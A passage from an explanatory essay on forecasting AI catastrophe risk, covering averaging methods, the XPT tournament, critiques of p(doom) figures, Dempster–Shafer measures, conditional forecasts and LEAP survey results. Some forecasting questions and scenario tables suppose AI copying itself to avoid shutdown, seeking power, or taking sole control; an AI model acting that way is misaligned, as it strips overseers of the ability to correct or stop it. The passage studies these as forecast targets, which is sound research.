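If the most sceptical person's answer changes from 1% to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than four-fifths. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else said, and some XPT participants did answer zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which applies several averages to the tournament's forecasts, leaves out the zeros, which is convenient but removes the most sceptical people from the result.

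As the dispute over Bates's figure showed, the arithmetic mean suits one person's belief across several possible worlds. The advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it responds consistently to new evidence. Suppose two people say 10% and 50%, then learn something that triples the odds of catastrophe. Their answers rise to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds, expressed as a probability, rises from 25% to 50%, which is also a tripling of the odds. The arithmetic mean rises from 30% to 50%, whereas tripling the odds of 30% would give 56%.

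The median protects against one careless or extreme answer, but it ignores a lot of information. In the first row of the table, the person who answered 20% could have answered 80% without changing the median. No method is best for every purpose, so a reader needs to know which one produced a published figure.

### How far apart forecasters are

The choice of average matters a lot in the XPT because the forecasts varied so widely. For extinction from AI by 2100, the 5th percentile of participants' forecasts was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was about 37%. Averaging just those two figures gives 18.5% with the arithmetic mean and about 0.08% with the geometric mean of odds.

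Excluding zeros, the highest answer among the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of existential risk, gave 0.00002% for AI by 2070 when pressed for a figure. That would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of superforecasters. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty on the 2100 question, and two gave far lower ones. Their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

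The differences within each group were therefore larger than the difference between the groups' medians, so knowing whether someone is an expert or a superforecaster gives only a rough idea of their p(doom).

Ratios can exaggerate disagreement about tiny risks. Estimates of one in a million and one in a billion differ by a factor of a thousand, but hardly anyone would act differently on them. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 and only eight times for extinction by 2100, but the gap grew from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Karger points out that the decision determines which comparison matters. A cost-benefit calculation uses absolute probabilities, so it depends on the gap in percentage points.

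The same choice affects how much closer the tournament's debates appear to have brought people. Before they discussed the subject, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because news during the tournament could have caused it.

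### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that these probabilities should play no role in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a forecast and conclude that none works for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can first look at how often similar events, known as a reference class, have happened. For example, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, a figure based on past deaths. Nobody can count past cases of extinction from AI, and people disagree about whether past technologies or past species are the better comparison.

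A probability can be estimated from a tested theory instead of from past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth because the laws of motion have passed many tests. A person can use a chain of premises such as Carlsmith's to organise their judgements about AI, but no one has tested whether such chains give accurate probabilities.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if she had a good record. But a record on ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events, and scoring does little to correct mistakes about them. Under one common rule, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Saying 1% for a one-in-a-million event that doesn't happen adds only 0.0001 points to her penalty. Saying 60% instead of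 70% for an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.07 points, 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score while exaggerating tiny risks by a factor of 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

Forecasting researchers accept much of the criticism. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. They respond by trying to improve the methods.

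AI Impacts defends the numbers by arguing that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on someone's view of its benefits and dangers. If no reliable model exists, it prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a reason to ask experts for estimates, but it doesn't show that a policy should depend on whether the answer is 3% or 12%.

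People often don't need to know which estimate is right, because a decision may depend only on whether the risk reaches a threshold, the lowest probability at which an action is worthwhile. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government considers the rule worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. The threshold is then 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above it, so the government can adopt the rule without knowing which group is right. If the government required a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, the threshold would be 1%, and the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions.

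Karger recommends this kind of check. If a decision stays the same at 0.3% and at 3%, it is fairly robust to the disagreement, and if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. The check only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because some XPT forecasts are far below any plausible threshold and the government also has to guess how much the rule would reduce the risk.

Unreliability also gives no support to a very low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

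P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose someone's argument gives a one-in-a-million risk, but she sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 1% if it were. Her overall estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the argument's figure. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If her argument gives 99.99%, but she sees a 1% chance that it is flawed and would say 50% in that case, she should report about 99.5%.

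Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1% and the 50% are no better founded than the original figures. That seems right, so nobody can use the formula to work out what the risk is. It can still show that a person needs extraordinary confidence in an argument before giving a probability close to 0 or 100%.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability may convey too little about how much a person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends adding two measures called Belief and Plausibility. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, an existing field of mathematics.

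He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

- **Belief** counts only the evidence that a star will come up. One side certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6.
- **Probability**, on Lohn's method, comes from the sides that the person has seen. One of the three has a star, so it is 1/3.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so it is 4/6.

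Lohn would describe an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that it will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N) and her ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N).

Two very different triplets can produce the concerned group's initial 25%, and a policymaker who heard only that figure could not tell them apart. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she has all the relevant information, and her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. An expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing either way. Her Belief is 0.1% and her Plausibility is 99.7%, but her probability is also 25% because the little evidence she has splits one to three for and against catastrophe.

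The two experts' probabilities match because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. If the second expert instead split her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be almost 50%, while the first expert's would still be 25%. Splitting the die's unknown sides the same way would make the chance of rolling a star 5/12 rather than 1/3. The evidence doesn't determine how to treat the unknown sides, so someone has to decide.

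Lohn also shows that people can agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give different probabilities. A sceptic at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned person at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has one of 25%. They have the same Belief (the first number) and differ only over how much evidence there is against catastrophe (the second) and how much they don't know (the third).

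He offers this as a mathematical possibility, and it probably doesn't describe the two groups in the 2023 debate, who also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. Asking both for triplets would at least show how much of the gap comes from evidence on each side and how much from ignorance.

Combining experts' estimates requires more choices. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident in catastrophe and another is 20%, and the analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

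| What the remainder means | Method | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
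| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The two rules differ in how they handle conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's points away from it. If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this 29% as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest.

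Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's rule therefore treats 15% and 20% as two separate reasons to doubt that catastrophe will happen, and combines them into 4.2%. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have judged the same evidence. If neither expert admits any ignorance, it takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 17%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so pooling seems more suitable for them than either rule.

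Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable. He also accepts that experts may judge them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. His main aim is clearer communication, and the case for the methods is stronger on that point. He suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and the answers could be useful even without numbers.

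Deciding whether to act still requires judgement, even with the extra figures. If a government's threshold for action were 1%, the second expert's Belief of 0.1% would be below it and the Plausibility of 99.7% far above it, so the government would have to decide how much weight to give to what nobody knows.

### How the 2022 forecasts have scored

The XPT included short-range questions partly to find out whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. By September 2025, outcomes were available for 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes of four questions.

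| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
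| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On any one question, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

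The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have expected faster change in general, which was right for AI but wrong for climate technology.

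The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation.

The institute found only near-zero correlations, none of them statistically significant, between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk. More accurate members of the public, however, tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

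The test had little chance of finding a link between forecasting accuracy and views on catastrophe. Karger had noted before the results came in that people who disagreed about catastrophe often made similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show which of them were more accurate. The accuracy scores also combined AI with energy, weapons and other subjects, so someone who was right about mathematics benchmarks could still have lowered their score by misjudging the price of hydrogen.

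More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has affirmed it, that would be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, though it would not show whether AGI leads to catastrophe.

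## How conditioning changes a forecast

Any forecast for 2100, even of population or electricity, depends on whether a catastrophe happens first. A forecast conditional on survival leaves out the worlds in which catastrophe has occurred, while an unconditional forecast includes every possible world, weighted by its probability. The same person can honestly give both, and a reader who confuses them can be wrong by years or decades.

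### Means and probabilities

Suppose a demographer expects 10 billion people to be alive in 2100 if humanity survives, and sees a 10% chance of extinction before then. Out of 1,000 equally likely worlds, 900 have an average of 10 billion people and 100 have none. The average across all 1,000 is 9 billion. In general, if p is the probability of catastrophe,

unconditional mean = (1 − p) × mean if humanity survives + p × mean if catastrophe happens

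The last term is zero here only because the catastrophe is extinction. If it left 4 billion people alive, the unconditional mean would be 9.4 billion (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4). If AI took permanent control without killing anyone, the population forecast might not change. Anyone who adjusts a forecast for p(doom) therefore has to specify what the world would look like after the catastrophe.

Probabilities follow the same rule, because a probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster might put the chance of fusion supplying most of the world's electricity in 2100 at 60% if humanity survives, and the chance of extinction before then at 25%. Her unconditional probability of fusion doing so should be 45% (0.75 × 60%).

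A forecaster who assumes there will be no catastrophe should also adjust the rest of her forecast. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if it arrives in 2030 and 10% if it arrives in 2060. Out of 100 possible worlds, 30 get AGI in 2030 and avoid catastrophe, and 45 get it in 2060 and avoid catastrophe. Her forecast for the worlds without catastrophe should therefore give 2060 a 60% chance (45 out of 75), instead of keeping her original 50%.

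### Medians and dates

Forecasts of when something will happen usually give a median, because an event that might never happen has no average date. The chance of a catastrophe affects medians differently from means.

Let F(t) be the chance that a technology arrives by year t if humanity survives, and assume that a catastrophe would stop it from ever arriving. The unconditional chance that it arrives by year t is then (1 − p) × F(t). The median is the year in which this reaches 50%, so

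F(t) = 0.5 ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.556. The unconditional median is therefore the 56th percentile of the survival distribution, which is the distribution of dates the forecaster would give if she assumed survival. The last column of the table shows the result for a technology that, given survival, is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2130.

| Probability of catastrophe | Percentile of the survival distribution | Unconditional median |
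|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 2080 |
| 10% | 56th | 2086 |
| 25% | 67th | 2097 |
| 40% | 83rd | 2113 |
| 50% | 100th | 2130 |
| Above 50% | None | None |

Someone whose p(doom) is above 50% gives the technology less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, so their forecast has no median arrival date. For example, someone with a p(doom) of 60% would have no median date even if they were certain that survivors would have the technology by 2060.

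The size of the shift depends on how unsure the forecaster is about the date. If the technology were certain to arrive between 2030 and 2040 given survival, a 25% chance of catastrophe would delay the median by less than two years.

The formula applies only if the catastrophe would come before the event being forecast. AGI has to exist before it can wipe out humanity, so that risk doesn't push back the forecast date for AGI, but it does push back the dates for anything people hoped to do afterwards.

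LEAP's date for AGI is conditional on most panelists agreeing that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. To count as AGI, the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most panelists do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

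Multiplying by 0.8 gives an unconditional chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between the 50th and the 75th, which is 2057 or 2058 if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a reader could easily take to mean that the experts saw a 50% chance by then. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is also about 40%. These results are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

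The other 20% includes worlds where progress is slow, but also any world in which humanity dies out before the vote that decides the outcome, even if an AGI caused the extinction.

### Conditions that forecasters choose

Some forecasters state which outcomes they are excluding. According to LessWrong's *Futurism* index page, Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers on 16 May 2021 what 2040 would probably look like "assuming no singularity", meaning no extremely powerful AGI and no intelligence explosion. He wanted a business-as-usual picture that people would be foolish not to plan for, and added that planning for it did not mean counting on it. His own list included self-driving cars, a world economy nearly twice as large, and chatbots that a billion people talk to every day.

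Such a list gives only a lower limit on the unconditional probabilities. If Kokotajlo had thought household robots 90% likely without a singularity, and a singularity 50% likely, his overall probability for household robots would have been at least 45%. How far above 45% it was would depend on what happens to households after a singularity.

One reader found the predictions about AI odd, given the assumption that no singularity happens by 2040. Fast progress in AI makes a singularity more likely, so its absence should make us suspect that progress had slowed. The forecasts for chatbots should then be more modest than a simple extension of the trend. Forecasts for topics unrelated to AI would need less adjustment.

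In 2023 the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave tentative probabilities for the state of the world at the end of 2100. They cover every outcome, so anyone can work out what they imply under different conditions. The table's last column leaves out extinction, dictatorship and permanent rule by an unaligned AI.

| World in 2100 | Unconditional | If humans are not extinct | If there is no existential catastrophe |
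|---|---|---|---|
| As similar to 2023 as 2023 was to 1946 | 73% | 75% | 87% |
| An unaligned AI is in sole control | 9% | 9% | – |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as abuse of digital minds | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Aligned AI and a great future | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Someone has used AI to set up a world dictatorship | 4% | 4% | – |
| Humans are extinct because of an unaligned AI | 1% | – | – |
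| Humans are extinct for another reason | 2% | – | – |

Wildeford put the chance of extinction at only 3%, so assuming that humans are not extinct hardly changes the forecast. Assuming no existential catastrophe raises the chance of a broadly familiar world by 14 percentage points. For someone who expects most catastrophes to leave people alive, a forecast "conditional on survival" can therefore differ considerably depending on whether "survival" means avoiding extinction or avoiding any existential catastrophe.

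Wildeford also gave a 28% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years if people build "minimal menace" AI (roughly, the least capable AI that could threaten humanity) by 2070. This is twice the 14% in his table for AI takeover, AI-enabled dictatorship and extinction from unaligned AI. The figures are compatible because the 28% is conditional on the AI being built and includes catastrophes well after 2100.

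### Alexander's conditional steps

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attaches a condition to nearly every estimate in his 2026 essay *My AI Opinions*. He defines the point of no return as the moment after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

| Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (his definition of AGI) | No international pause, nuclear war or similar disaster | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
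| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | AGI exists | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 |
| AI reaches the point of no return | AGI exists | 25% within 3 years, 50% within 10, 75% within 50 |
| The first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity | Companies keep up their present safety efforts | 20% |
| The first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity | Companies do only what normal commercial incentives encourage | 50% |
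| Humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way | Those AIs do not eliminate humanity | 30% |

Under present safety efforts, the chance of either kind of catastrophe is 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, which matches the chance of elimination alone. His figure would more than double if it included permanent dictatorship and other lasting losses. The steps rest on slightly different assumptions, because Alexander assumes no nuclear war in his dates but includes the chance of one on the way to superintelligence in his 30%.

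His dates also assume no pause, although he thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. The formula for medians gives an upper limit on how far this could shift his median. If every such pause came before AGI and delayed it for decades, his unconditional median would be the 83rd percentile of his no-pause dates (0.5 ÷ 0.6), which is later than 2045. The true shift is smaller because some pauses would come after AGI.

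Alexander keeps his p(doom) at 20% despite a 40% chance of a pause, rather than cutting it to 12% (0.6 × 20%). He reasons that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, for example because AI was advancing slowly or an early accident had frightened people. A pause would also mostly postpone the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no deadline. He suspects that his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it overall, and rounds both to 20%.

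If the risk were 23% without a pause and 18% overall, and a pause had a 40% chance of happening, the risk in worlds with a pause would be 10.5%, since 0.6 × 23% + 0.4 × 10.5% = 18%. Agreeing to a pause would reduce the risk by less than the difference between 23% and 10.5%, because part of that difference arises from pauses happening in safer worlds. A long pause would also leave time for other disasters. Alexander gives bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline a 5% chance each over 30 years, so the chance of at least one is about 14% if they are independent.

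He makes the same distinction in his estimates of the politics. He gives only a 15% chance that talks would produce a good pause if the US government decided today that it wanted one. This assumes that the government's attitude changes "magically" while everything else stays the same. In reality, the government would probably change its mind after something alarming, which might also make China more willing to agree.

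### Questions that become void

Prediction platforms can build a condition into a question by voiding the question if the condition fails. A market then refunds its traders, and a forecasting contest doesn't score the answers. Answers to such a question therefore estimate the probability of the event given the condition.

Extinction has a similar effect on every market because nobody would be left to collect. The person who thinks fusion is 45% likely to supply most electricity in 2100, but 60% likely if humanity survives, should be willing to pay up to 60 cents (ignoring interest) for a contract that pays $1 if fusion does. If humanity dies out, having bought the contract makes her no worse off. A market's long-range prices are therefore closer to forecasts conditional on survival, even if the question doesn't mention survival.

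### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

In LEAP's ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of a global catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress. The table gives the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Deadline | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Ratio | Difference |
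|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples such as writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently developing new cures for cancer.

The slow scenario still involves considerable progress. AI can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people, and no car can drive itself everywhere. The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable cost, whether or not people use it.

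A November 2025 post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that LEAP's slowest scenario is already ambitious and that none of the scenarios describes stagnation. Respondents might take the scenarios as a guide to what is plausible and expect more progress. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress. He added that some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Experts who answered the catastrophe question may therefore have had very different worlds in mind.

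Both scenarios stop at 2030. Even if progress is slow until then, AI has another 70 years to become dangerous by 2100, which helps to explain why the slow scenario still carries a 2% risk.

An overall estimate also requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's predicted vote shares for 2030 were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Someone who used these shares as probabilities, and put the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario between 2% and 10%, would have an overall estimate between 3.8% and 7.8%.

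The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With slow progress, an expert who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and AI's share at 30% would have a total of about 7%, leaving about 5% for other causes. The rapid scenario also leaves 5% (15% − 10%), so nearly all the extra risk seems to come from AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen, while others saw substantial dangers that had little to do with AI.

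In the ninth wave, respondents forecast when AI would first cause a smaller disaster, defined as a single event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups' median date was 2035 if it happened at all, so the experts' unconditional chance by 2035 is about 31%, half of 62%. The public's median chance by 2050 was only 35%. Because this is below 50%, the typical member of the public has no unconditional median date in that period.

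### Why the difference is not the effect of speed

Rapid progress may account for only part of the eight-percentage-point difference in risk by 2100 shown in the table. A world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, and some of those differences could be dangerous in themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the added risk.

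Imagine that half of all possible worlds have an AI race between great powers and half have cooperation. Progress is rapid in 60% of the racing worlds but only 20% of the cooperative ones. The risks of catastrophe are as follows.

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Racing worlds | 12% | 4% |
| Cooperative worlds | 4% | 1% |
| Average risk among worlds that have this speed | 10% | 2% |
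| Average risk if every world had this speed | 8% | 2.5% |

The third row matches LEAP's medians, which differ by eight points. But three-quarters of the rapid worlds are racing worlds, compared with a third of the slow ones. Changing the speed but not the politics would change the risk by only 5.5 points, as the last row shows. The other 2.5 points come from the race, which statisticians call a confounder because it affects both speed and risk.

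The bias could also go the other way. If developers slowed down because they had found signs of danger, slow worlds would contain more dangerous AI than they otherwise would, and the comparison would understate the effect of speed.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts suggest that assuming faster AI progress also changed what experts believed about the present. The experts expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Their forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion, even though the survey took place in the middle of that year. Faster progress in the remaining months could explain some of that gap, but experts may also have reasoned that if AI is going to be so capable by 2030, it must already be doing more damage than people realise.

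Optimistic and pessimistic experts both gave a causal reason for at least part of the added risk of catastrophe, writing that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

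Experts also saw political risks, giving roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. The next survey wave covered benefits of rapid progress, such as longer lives and greater wealth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

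### Conditional trees

Conditional forecasts can also help people decide which future events to watch. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tested on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree starts with a person's current estimate and splits on whether some earlier event happens. Each branch can split again on a later event, and ends with the estimate the person would hold if everything on that branch had happened.

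The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. It asked them to name events, usually for three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimates. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 debate, spent about a minute on each question and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven concerned experts answered random selections from the shortlist.

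McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how far the answer would move a person's estimate on average:

value = P(event) × D(estimate if it happens) + P(no event) × D(estimate if it doesn't)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one. The largest possible value is that of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives the share of a person's uncertainty that answering the question would remove.

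In the 2023 study's example of Alice, the question of whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown has a share of about 2%. An event that would raise her forecast from 20% to 90%, but had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, would have a share of about 0.2%.

For each of six questions, the table gives the average share of uncertainty that knowing the answer would remove and the average factor by which a "yes" would multiply a person's estimate.

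| Event | Superforecasters: share | Superforecasters: factor | Experts: share | Experts: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops many people from using their money, voting or moving freely, by 2030 | 3.6% | 13 | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk, by 2050 | 6.3% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 2.4 | 3.0% | 1.4 |
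| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention, by 2070 | 0.5% | 1.3 | 10.2% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 0.8 | 14.7% | 1.5 |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test, by 2030 | 0.3% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters would learn most from visible harm, and experts from whether anyone has solved alignment. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, experts would become more worried, presumably because they would expect an unaligned one, but superforecasters would become less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. A question can rank highly just because its answer is a good clue to something else, since the institute did not require the links in a tree to be causal.

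The Turing test question in the last row came from a forecasting platform. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular platform questions. Platforms generally choose questions that interest their users rather than ones that would change an estimate of extinction risk.

The rankings are much less reliable than the method. None of the differences between the questions' average scores was statistically significant, and one superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the first row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their 0.1% estimate therefore comes from scenarios in which AI first takes away people's money or freedoms (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

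Seven superforecasters also gave estimates for combinations of events, and the institute used these to build a full tree. Their average estimate of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if a panel of experts concluded by 2030 that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be feasible at low cost, and AI then killed over a million people without an effective response. They put the chance of both at 2.82%, so this branch accounts for about a fifth of the total risk (0.0282 × 6.21% ≈ 0.18%). If neither happened, the estimate would fall by about half.

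The starting figure of 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% average in the main survey several months earlier. Five of the seven forecasters had not changed their estimates, but one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether these two changed their estimates because of the news or because they had thought through the combinations.

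## Economic growth with a chance of catastrophe

Most economists expect AI to raise economic growth modestly, and the main recent surveys don't give separate forecasts with and without a catastrophe. A few economic models include both growth and extinction. In these models, the extinction risk that a boom would justify ranges from almost none to anything short of certainty, depending mainly on how much people who are already well off would gain from becoming far richer.

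### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the five-year average of yearly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. They gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The table gives the medians.

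| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect economic growth of about 2.0% over the next few years and 1.7% in the long run, so 2.5% is a little optimistic. It is also almost exactly the US growth rate over the past five years. With rapid progress, the median forecast across all the experts was about 4%, roughly the US average between 1951 and 1973.

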